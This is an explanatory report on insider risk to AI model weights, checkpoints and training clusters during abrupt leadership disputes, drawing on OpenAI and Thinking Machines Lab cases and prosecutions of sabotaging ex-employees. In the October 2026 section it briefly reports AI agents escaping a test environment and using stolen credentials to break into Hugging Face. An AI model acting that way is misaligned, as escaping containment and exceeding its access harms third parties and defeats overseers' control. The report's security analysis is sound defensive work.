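# Insider access to AI model weights and infrastructure during abrupt leadership disputes

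## What can insiders at an AI company reach?

When an AI company abruptly removes an executive or a team, the people leaving may still have access to its most valuable systems. They may be able to copy its models, alter or delete them, shut down the computers that train them, or take its methods to a competitor. Security specialists call this insider risk, a subject much older than AI. No ousted AI leader is publicly known to have taken a model, so any judgement of the danger relies on a few disputes at AI companies, the actions of dismissed staff in other industries, and expert opinion, which are not equally strong evidence.

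### Weights, checkpoints and clusters

The asset most worth stealing is a model's weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training. Training runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a guide from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model, which is the trained architecture and weights together, from a system, which is something larger built with that model. A chatbot with filters and user accounts is a system, and someone who copies its weights does not get the filters or accounts.

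According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief who had a model's weights would need only two other things to use it. The first is computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The second is the architecture, the layout of the network, which the thief might work out from the weights. By contrast, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old now, but running a model still costs a small fraction of what it costs to make one.

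Training takes weeks or months on a training cluster of thousands of linked processors with shared storage. Software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not wipe out the work. A late checkpoint can be worth nearly as much as the finished model, so a company rarely has only one set of weights in one place to protect. RAND counted five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service, and sites where a separate organisation runs the model.

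An AI company also cannot lock everything away. OpenAI conceded in *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* that researchers cannot train new models unless weights sit on research machines, and that attackers can then target the credentials for those machines. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* adds that researchers need enough access to get their work done.

### Four people at an imaginary company

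Most staff only use these systems. Privileged access is permission to change the systems, or to change what other people may do on them. A hypothetical company might have a chief executive, a head of infrastructure who runs the cluster, a researcher who trains models on it, and an engineer who works for the cloud partner that owns the building and the machines. Their permissions might look like this.

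| | Can read | Can change | Can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Business plans, test results, the model's answers | Almost nothing technical | Budgets, hiring, exceptions to security rules |
| Head of infrastructure | Nearly everything, including checkpoints and access logs | The cluster, its storage and backups, everyone's permissions | Requests for access |
| Researcher | Source code, experiment results, weights of the models under study | Training code, training data, experimental versions of a model | A colleague's code change |
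| Cloud partner's engineer | The state of the hardware, and stored data that is mostly encrypted | Power, machines and network links beneath the cluster | Maintenance work and visits to the data centre |

A careful company would reduce the access described in the second row. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI built a tool that grants researchers temporary access to only what they need, and the company requires several people to approve infrastructure changes.

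Formal rank is a poor guide to what an insider can reach. The chief executive outranks everyone else in the table but could not copy a single checkpoint unaided. However, the chief executive can tell the head of infrastructure to grant access, and ordinarily the head of infrastructure would probably do it. RAND's list of 38 ways to get at weights includes access that an organisation's own executives knowingly approve. RAND recommends that every full copy of the weights require the consent of several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. That seems right in normal times, but in a leadership dispute that executive may be one of the parties.

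The table's row for researchers probably understates their access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what AI security can learn from the vetting and monitoring of staff, observe that insiders typically gain access beyond what their role gives them. RAND noted in 2024 that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings routinely gave its users the full weights. To protect against insiders, RAND suggested that a company let at most 100 people run their own code against the weights through a restricted channel, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of the experts it consulted held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's figures are recommendations and do not show how many people have such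 access at any real company.

The partner's engineer poses a different problem because the AI company did not hire this person and cannot fire them. For the data centres it plans with foreign governments, OpenAI has promised continuous oversight of everyone with access to its systems and models. But overseeing another firm's staff depends on notices reaching the right people in time. The Interagency Security Committee's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024), a guide for US federal agencies, describes a contractor that dismissed a worker just before a holiday weekend. The contractor told its government contact, who told the badging office, where nobody saw the notice until the following week. Over the weekend, the worker walked into a government building, took restricted documents and left a threatening letter.

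### Who counts as an insider

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the standard definition of an insider as anyone who "has or had" permission to use an organisation's resources, or inside knowledge of them. This includes a chief executive whom the board has just dismissed and a contractor who left last year. Insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge against the organisation. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* adds that they may do the harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

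Martin and Mercer define the term more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust. The broader definition works better for leadership disputes, because an engineer may copy a model in good faith on the chief executive's instruction and learn an hour later that the board had already removed the chief executive. The copy still exists even though the engineer betrayed nobody.

### Five kinds of harm

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, name three bad outcomes a rogue employee could cause with a company's internal models: theft of the weights, sabotage of research, and direct misuse. Their guide covers catastrophic risk from those models and leaves out other insider harms. In a leadership dispute, insiders can also refuse to hand over control or take what they know to a rival.

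Copying the weights is the harm that no one can undo. The original stays in place, so the company may not notice, and anyone holding a copy outside the company can train away the safety measures and run the model without monitoring. The size of the weights gives some protection, because frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024 and moving that much data is conspicuous. Still, Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that its protections did not then cover "sophisticated insiders".

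Insiders can destroy or alter systems without taking any data out of the building. Deleting checkpoints or stopping the cluster can set work back by months, but everyone finds out. Delaney and colleagues worry more about changes that go unnoticed. Someone who corrupts training data, or the tests used to decide whether a model is safe, may damage every later model built with them, and the damage may be hard to trace. RAND's recommendations help only partly, since they concern theft and mostly don't cover keeping systems intact and running.

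An insider with ordinary permission to send questions to an internal model can misuse it without access to its weights. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI did so with GPT-4 for about six months, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some internal versions lack the public versions' safety filters. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to tell regulators how many people can use a model, how many can retrain it and how many can reach its weights, with a separate count for the unfiltered versions.

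If only the head of infrastructure knows a master password or holds the key that decrypts the backups, they can lock the company out of its own cluster by refusing to share it. CISA's definition covers this because it includes harm to the availability of data and systems as well as to their secrecy. RAND's strictest level of protection forbids any alternative way of recovering keys, which hinders thieves but would also prevent the company from recovering its keys if a key holder walked out.

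Knowledge is the easiest thing for insiders to take, and the company will have more trouble recovering it than anything else they take. RAND focused on weights partly because a model's architecture is so much smaller that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and because many more people need to know it. The same is true of algorithmic insights, the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to build.

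Cutting off a departing person's accounts stops further copying, deletion and misuse from the moment it takes effect. It does not recover a password that only that person knows, or erase what they remember.

### Why a sudden dispute differs

The Interagency Security Committee's guide sets deadlines for ending access after ordinary departures, according to risk. Access should end within 18 hours for a retirement or an untroubled resignation, which are low risk, and within four hours for a layoff, which is moderate risk. Removal for poor performance, misconduct or security reasons is high risk, and the limit is one hour. According to the guide, the danger is greatest at the moment of removal or in the hours and days around it. The deadlines are meant to address workplace violence as much as data security, and they are based on judgment rather than a measured rate of harm. Infosecurity Magazine's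 *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA revised its main insider threat guide on 9 September 2026 and added material on adverse separations.

A leadership dispute differs from this pattern in several ways. Each difference is a reason to expect higher risk, but only evidence from actual disputes and dismissals can show whether that is right.

The dismissal script tells managers to give the IT department the date and time of the meeting so that IT can switch off the person's access then. If the person being dismissed is the head of infrastructure, that notice goes to them or to people who report to them. They may also have set up dozens of service accounts, which are used by software and keep working after IT disables their creator's login. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-management firm SailPoint, argues in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts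 AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that machine accounts and AI agents now count as insiders.

Time is also short, often by design. The federal guide calls for a team from personnel, legal and security to assess the individual beforehand, partly by asking colleagues about temperament and recent behaviour. A board that means to surprise its chief executive cannot do this without revealing its plan, and the secrecy it needs for the removal also keeps security staff from preparing. The checklist is poorly suited to a chief executive because it has a space for a supervisor's initials beside each step, and a chief executive's supervisor is a board whose members may all have other jobs.

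Employees who stay keep their authorised access when the company closes a departing executive's account. The guide's advice depends on them reporting a former colleague who sends threats or tries to return. But after a leadership dispute they may side with the person who left, as most of OpenAI's staff did when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

It may also be unclear whose orders are valid. Suppose the board dismisses the chief executive, the chief executive calls the vote invalid, and both instruct the head of infrastructure to lock the other side out. Whichever instruction the head of infrastructure follows, the other side can call it sabotage. Definitions of insider threat depend on authorised access, but here the two sides disagree about who can authorise it.

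Ousted leaders also have reasons not to harm the company. They are conspicuous, they often own shares that a leak would devalue, and they may hope to get their jobs back. These reasons are weaker for a subordinate who loses a job alongside the leader and has no shares to protect or post to return to. Martin and Mercer warn that much established practice in personnel security has only limited evidence behind it, so the usual intuitions about who becomes dangerous deserve some suspicion.

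## What happened to access in past AI company disputes?

Reporters covering leadership disputes at AI companies rarely ask when the losing side's accounts were disabled, and companies rarely volunteer the answer. Coverage mostly focuses on why the leaders fell out and where the losing side will work next. As a result, two disputes at OpenAI and one at the startup Thinking Machines Lab are well documented, but little has been published about their security aspects. The public accusations in these disputes concern confidential information and an executive's email, and none concerns model weights or a training cluster.

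### OpenAI, November 2023

At about noon on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board told Sam Altman on a video call that it was removing him as chief executive. He had five to ten minutes' notice. Within half an hour, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, called Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chairman, to tell him. According to a timeline Brockman posted that evening, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had learned of the plan the night before, and the other managers heard only after Altman's removal. The board immediately made Murati interim chief executive, and the role changed hands twice more before the crisis ended.

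| Day | What happened | Chief executive at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board removes Altman. Brockman and three senior researchers resign. | Mira Murati (interim) |
| Saturday 18 November | The board discusses Altman's return and agrees in principle to resign, then misses the deadline. | Mira Murati (interim) |
| Sunday 19 November | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's headquarters. The board hires an outsider instead, and dozens of employees announce that they are leaving. | Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming service Twitch |
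| Monday 20 November | Microsoft says it is hiring Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threaten to resign. | Emmett Shear |
| Tuesday 21 November | The two sides agree that Altman will return under a new interim board. He is back in the post by the next day. | Altman's return agreed |

The people who ran OpenAI's logins probably had little or no warning of Altman's dismissal. If Brockman was right, the only manager who knew of the plan had one night to prepare. It remains unclear when OpenAI closed Altman's accounts, or whether it closed all of them. The best-known clue is a photograph he posted on the Sunday, two days after the dismissal, when he came to the office to negotiate. It shows him holding a guest badge, which he said he would never wear again. The front desk was therefore treating him as a visitor, but this is weak evidence about his accounts, since a company can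 cancel someone's badge without closing their logins.

Altman may not have been the main person to worry about. Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, probably had much more direct access to checkpoints, and the board had not planned to lose either of them. It removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to keep his job at the company. He resigned within hours, as did Pachocki and two other researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. Because the four chose when to leave, nobody could have told the IT department in advance when to close their accounts. As with Altman, it is unclear how quickly OpenAI did so.

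By Monday, almost everyone who still had access supported Altman. About 97 percent of employees (745 of 770) had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down, including Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier. Murati could have ordered a lockout while she was interim chief executive, but she, the chief strategy officer and the chief operating officer spent Sunday pressing for a new board. If the directors had tried to lock out everyone who signed, only 25 employees would have been left to run ChatGPT, and the directors would probably have needed some of the signatories to carry out the lockout.

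No copying or sabotage came to light. The staff had good reason to keep the company intact, because the crisis put at risk an imminent share sale at a valuation of $86 billion. They also had a lawful threat that was working. The outcome is therefore some evidence of how insiders behave when they expect to win and return to work, but much weaker evidence of how they behave when they expect to lose.

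Later inquiries did not fill in the missing details. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the investigation led to no published report. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk also sued the company and Altman, accusing them of breaking its founding agreement. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026, and the jury decided on 18 May that he had sued too late. That verdict did not settle what happened in November 2023 or who could log in to which systems.

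Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after his fellow founders rejected his proposal to take control, and later started a rival company, xAI. At the trial on 30 April 2026, a lawyer asked him whether xAI had trained its models on the answers of OpenAI's models, a method called distillation. Musk called this a general practice among AI companies and, when the lawyer pressed him for a yes or no, replied "Partly". A customer can collect a model's answers, so a former leader could distil the company's models without insider access, and closing their old accounts would not prevent it.

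### Microsoft's copy

The board's control over OpenAI's models also depended on Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion in the company through cash and computing credits. OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft sold its own customers access to those models. Microsoft had little notice of Altman's removal. By Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered Altman a new AI research team to run, with Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry joining him. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that day that Microsoft had the rights, the people and the computing power to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared.

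OpenAI could not have kept researchers away from its models by revoking their access, because Microsoft issues its own engineers' accounts and has copies of the weights on the machines it uses to serve customers. A researcher locked out of OpenAI on Friday could have joined Microsoft the following week and, without stealing anything, worked on much the same models under Microsoft's licence.

The employees who signed the letter wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI who wanted to move. If those employees had moved, Microsoft would have had both the right to use the current models and most of the people who knew how to train the next one. The board would still have controlled OpenAI's own copies of the models, but would have had hardly anyone to work on them.

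Microsoft's access was probably less complete than Nadella made it sound. A company can have the right to use a model without having a copy, or have a copy that it cannot decrypt. Microsoft could presumably use the versions it was already selling to customers. It is less clear whether its staff could have opened OpenAI's experimental checkpoints, or the code and data behind them, without OpenAI's help.

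The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built such a system, so in principle the directors could have narrowed Microsoft's rights with a vote. This would have changed what Microsoft could lawfully do with later models, but it would not have removed any files from Microsoft's machines.

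A partner's copy can also protect against sabotage. If an angry insider had deleted OpenAI's checkpoints that weekend, the versions Microsoft was running would have survived. For a company that fears sabotage more than losing exclusive control, sharing its models may be worthwhile. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a 27 percent stake, and the companies extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models into the 2030s.

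### Thinking Machines Lab, January 2026

Murati later left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. In January 2026 she dismissed the company's chief technology officer and co-founder, Barret Zoph, who had also come from OpenAI.

Zoph told Murati on Monday 12 January that he was considering leaving, and she fired him that Wednesday, according to a staff memo by Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes the memo from Bloomberg's reporting. The Wall Street Journal described a tense meeting two days before the dismissal, at which Zoph and two others asked for Zoph to have more power over decisions and Murati asked why he had not been doing his job. Roughly an hour after Murati announced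 Zoph's departure, Simo announced that he was returning to OpenAI with two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. She said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks".

None of these accounts covers which systems Zoph could use or when the company cut him off. His position is also unclear. He was chief technology officer by title, but according to the Journal's sources he had returned from a break in July 2025 to a technical role with fewer responsibilities. Zoph said that managers commonly make such moves and that he had worked on several projects in that role. A demotion of this kind need not reduce a person's access, because someone who moves from managing researchers to doing research may well need more direct access to code and models.

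The federal guide's one-hour limit for high-risk departures starts when the person is removed, but Zoph had told his chief executive two days earlier that he might leave, and OpenAI had been recruiting him for weeks before that. As far as outsiders know, he had a trusted employee's access throughout. Nothing public shows that he misused it. But someone in his position who wanted to take something would sensibly do it during those weeks, so closing the account on the day of the dismissal would be too late.

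People close to Thinking Machines told WIRED that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, according to Gizmodo. The sources were anonymous and came from one side of the dispute, and Gizmodo's account does not identify the information or the competitors. Core Memory reported that Murati told employees the reason for Zoph's departure was "unethical conduct", a broad phrase. The Journal's sources gave a different explanation, citing complaints about Zoph's performance and personal conduct that were unrelated to company secrets.

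Zoph rejected the company's version. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, he said that Thinking Machines fired him only after learning that he would leave. He said the company had never told him that performance or unethical conduct was the reason, and he called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". His statement does not directly address whether he passed information to a rival. Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff about the allegation of unethical conduct, "We do not share these concerns", but OpenAI was hiring him and had an interest in saying so.

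The public record does not show whether Murati suspected a leak or, if she did, when. If she already suspected one on Monday, leaving a chief technology officer's accounts open until Wednesday would have been a serious lapse. If she first suspected one on Wednesday, the company may have acted within the hour. If the allegation was only a minor addition to a dispute about power and performance, the case is not really evidence about leaks.

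The company may not have had many weights worth stealing. Kahn and Goldman wrote that its only product so far was Tinker, a tool that researchers use to adapt open-source models, and that it had not hinted when it would release a widely available model of its own. Anyone can download an open-source model, so stealing a copy would gain nothing. The company's research methods, unreleased work and plans were probably worth more.

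The visible damage was the loss of people. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had gone to Meta late in 2025. The day after Zoph's dismissal, journalists reported that two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving, with Guy going to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. A group departure also makes it hard for the company to decide whether to restrict access for those who may leave next, since treating every friend of the leader as a suspect would drive more of them out. Zoph returned to OpenAI but left again some months later.

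### OpenAI, October 2026

The third dispute involved a team rather than a chief executive. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in the week of 28 September 2026, and the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had studied whether people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Jasmine Wang had co-led the programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

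The dismissals came after OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the attack. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

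Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had called him into a meeting with its head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni described an "exit call". If a guard was waiting, OpenAI had probably also told its IT department when to close Korbak's accounts, but neither side has described that part.

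OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Journal's report was more specific, alleging that the three had passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's summary in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

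On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They argued that the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni had been coordinating with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. They said he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about one of OpenAI's models, and said that nobody had ever raised with them a rumour about a leaked board-level memo.

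OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but again gave no specifics, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The two sides contradict each other most directly over METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests the work with METR was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

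Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published the logs and messages it holds. Even the logs might not settle it. They could show that Korbak sent a document to METR on a certain day, but whether that was a leak or part of his job depends on what he had permission to share, which the two sides disagree about. The problem will grow if OpenAI keeps Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Those evaluators would be insiders under the usual definition, and staff would need to know exactly what they may show the evaluators. The three asked OpenAI to write those rules down. They also argued that their dismissal would frighten colleagues out of raising concerns, which OpenAI disputes.

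Wang's case is the only one of these disputes in which anyone has publicly described a failure to remove access. She said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the executive's mailbox for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them from hers. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

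This is Wang's account, and OpenAI has not publicly given details that would confirm or contradict it. But the account is specific, and OpenAI could easily check it against its IT department's record of requests. It also describes an ordinary failure, in which a permission granted for a good reason outlasts that reason because removing it is a small task that nobody treats as urgent.

Closing Wang's own account on the day she left would normally have ended her access to the mailbox too. The risk arose earlier, while she was still a trusted employee, and it lasted even though she wanted the access removed. An insider with worse intentions would have kept quiet and gone on reading. An executive's mailbox is unlikely to contain model weights, but it may well contain plans to dismiss someone. Directors who arrange a surprise removal by email are relying on the IT department to have already removed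 every old permission of this kind.

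## What have dismissed insiders done elsewhere?

The AI disputes produced no known sabotage or theft of weights, so evidence about what dismissed insiders do with access they still have has to come from other industries. Criminal cases give the most detail because prosecutors have to establish facts that companies usually keep private, such as exactly when an account was closed and how much the repairs cost.

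### Four prosecutions

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers with earlier convictions for computer crime, worked for a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them. The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* identifies the company as Opexus. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026), the company fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025 after discovering Sohaib's felony conviction.

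The company closed Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., roughly when it fired him. He tried to connect five minutes later and failed, but Muneeb's connection still worked. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Muneeb gave the command to delete a first database at about 4:56 and had deleted about 96 by 5:52. Many held sensitive investigative files or records of freedom of information requests. The announcement of Sohaib's conviction says the deletions took several hours, but the indictment gives more specific times.

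If the contractor had closed Muneeb's account at 5:50 p.m., it would have met the federal guide's one-hour deadline for high-risk dismissals but would probably still have lost nearly all the databases.

Closing his account at once would not have stopped Muneeb from copying files from the company laptop he still had. At 6:22 p.m. he began copying about 1,805 files to a USB drive. They belonged to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints. Not knowing all the database commands they needed did little to hinder the brothers, who asked an AI tool for help, according to the indictment.

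The dismissal also cannot explain all of their conduct. On 1 February, 17 days before they were fired, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had complained to the commission and gave it to Muneeb. Prosecutors alleged that Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network, and that he was still breaking into people's online accounts that December. A kinder dismissal might therefore have changed little. Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, and a jury convicted Sohaib in May. The Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026.

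Davis Lu's employer triggered his sabotage code by disabling his account. Lu had worked since 2007 as a software developer for an Ohio company, which The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) names as the power management firm Eaton. He began to sabotage the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. By August 2019 he had added code that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The company disabled it on 9 September, and the code locked out thousands of users around the world.

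The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* reports that Lu was terminated that day, while the department's other announcement reports that the company put him on leave. Both give October 2019 as the end of his employment, so leave seems more likely. If so, even a suspension, which a company might choose as a cautious first step, was enough to trigger the damage.

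Closing Lu's account triggered the lockout at Eaton, so closing it sooner would only have brought the lockout forward. Eaton's chance to prevent it came earlier, when a colleague could have reviewed the code Lu was adding. An AI company's head of infrastructure may have written much of the software that keeps a training cluster running. Before dismissing that person, the company needs to know what will stop working when their account closes.

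Kandula Nagaraju deleted his former employer's test servers four months after he left. NCS, an IT company in Singapore, ended his contract in October 2022 for poor performance, and his last day was 16 November. He had been on a team of 20 that managed a system for testing new software, and an administrator login for it still worked. He accessed the system six times in January 2023, once in February and 13 times in March, according to a court report by the broadcaster CNA, quoted in Slashdot's *Fired Employee Accessed NCS' Computer 'Test System' and Deleted Servers*. On 18 and 19 March he deleted the system's 180 virtual servers, which are software versions of separate computers. NCS found out the next day. The servers held no sensitive information, but Information Age's *Fired IT worker jailed for deleting servers* puts the loss at S$918,000.

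Sudhish Ramesh resigned from Cisco, the American networking company, rather than being dismissed. He left in about April 2018, after nearly two years on a team whose work gave him access to the servers behind WebEx Teams, a meeting and messaging service, according to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*. That September he entered Cisco's cloud systems without permission and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines. The Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network* records his admission that he acted recklessly, a lesser fault than intending to cause damage. The court documents give no reason for his actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Cisco Engineer Gets Two Years for $2.4M WebEx Attack*.

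| Case | Time from departure to harm | Access that remained | Damage | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhter brothers, US government contractor, 2025 | About six minutes | One brother's network account; company laptops | About 96 government databases deleted | Both convicted; sentencing hearing listed for 16 December 2026 |
| Davis Lu, Eaton, 2019 | None: disabling his account set off the damage | None needed: he had installed the code while employed | Thousands of users locked out; losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars | Four years in prison |
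| Kandula Nagaraju, NCS, 2023 | About four months | An administrator login | 180 test servers deleted; S$918,000 lost | Two years and eight months in prison |
| Sudhish Ramesh, Cisco, 2018 | About five months | Access to Cisco's cloud systems | More than 16,000 customer accounts down for up to two weeks; about $2.4 million in repairs and refunds | Two years in prison and a $15,000 fine |

The Akhter and Lu cases fit the federal guide's warning about the hours and days around a removal. Nagaraju and Ramesh did their damage months later, when their former employers had little reason to think about them. If NCS had monitored its systems closely for only the first month, it would have seen nothing, because Nagaraju's first known access came seven weeks after he left.

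### Patterns in larger collections

Four well-documented cases are a poor guide to how dismissed people usually behave. The best-known attempt to find patterns is *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues at the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders in critical sectors, such as finance, telecommunications and government, used computers to do deliberate damage.

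When they attacked, 59 percent of the insiders, or 29 people, had already left. Employers had fired 14 of them and laid off two, while 11 had resigned. This study's evidence about revenge by fired staff therefore comes from about 14 people, all of whom acted more than twenty years ago. A company that treats only dismissals as dangerous would have overlooked the 11 who resigned, as well as Ramesh.

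About 85 percent of the insiders held a grievance before the attack, nearly always about work. Keeney and colleagues identified a triggering event in 92 percent of cases. Dismissal was the most common, at 47 percent, followed by disputes with the employer and by demotions or transfers. The 2018 reorganisation in Lu's case would fit among these events. Most of the insiders held technical jobs, and nine in ten had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. Fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked.

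The peer-reviewed paper *Chronological Examination of Insider Threat Sabotage* (Claycomb, Huth and colleagues, 2012) gives more precise figures for timing, based on 15 reconstructed cases. In seven of them, the insider was clearly disgruntled more than 28 days before the attack. But in nine, the insider did nothing malicious until less than a day before it. Managers may therefore have weeks to notice that someone is unhappy, while security staff may have only hours to detect malicious activity. The sample is very small, and the researchers presented the work as a trial run for a larger study.

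People who steal information tend to act earlier, while they still work for the company. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) drew on 48 cases from CERT's files. CERT found that many thieves took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. Shaw and Stock (2011), psychologists who reviewed the research for the security company Symantec, put the share at more than half. They also reported that about 65 percent of the thieves had already accepted a job with a competitor or started a rival business, and that three-quarters took material their jobs allowed them to use.

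Grievance is less central to these thefts. Moore and colleagues describe two patterns. In one, an employee feels entitled to work they helped create, becomes dissatisfied, perhaps after the company refuses a raise, and takes the work to the next job. In the other, a leader who may be driven by ambition alone recruits colleagues to gather what a new venture will need. The group departures at AI companies may resemble the second pattern, but a group departure alone is poor evidence of theft, because colleagues often leave together without stealing anything.

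The kind of harm a researcher studies largely determines the motives they find. In the 2005 sabotage study, 84 percent of insiders wanted revenge at least in part. A 2004 companion study by some of the same researchers covered 23 incidents in banking and finance, most of them involving fraud. In that study, 81 percent of the insiders wanted money and only 23 percent wanted revenge. The *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, covered more than 120 cases of many kinds and found revenge to be the main motive in 6 percent. Combining these figures into a profile of "the insider" would be a mistake, because someone who deletes a company's checkpoints may have little in common with someone who sells them.

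Surveys by security vendors report much higher rates of wrongdoing. *Data Loss Risks During Downsizing* (2009), a study by the research firm Ponemon Institute that Symantec sponsored, surveyed 945 Americans who had lost or left a job in the previous year. Of these, 59 percent admitted keeping company data, and 24 percent said they could still get into their old employer's systems after leaving. Unlike the case collections, the survey includes people who did nothing wrong. But the 59 percent figure is weak evidence about serious theft. Symantec sold software to prevent data loss, the people who agree to answer such a survey may differ from those who don't, and "company data" is so broad that a salesperson who keeps a list of contacts counts as much as an engineer who takes the source code.

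### What these samples cannot show

All of the case collections start with harm that somebody discovered. Most of the cases also reached investigators or a court, so they overrepresent people who left a trail. Lu named his lockout code with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. Ramesh ran his code from his own Google cloud account. Police found that Nagaraju's laptop contained the script he had used. A more careful person might have done the same damage without appearing in any study.

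This bias matters especially for model weights, because owners notice deletion much sooner than copying. Case collections will therefore tend to undercount copying relative to destruction. No ousted leader is known to have stolen weights, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the company would have noticed.

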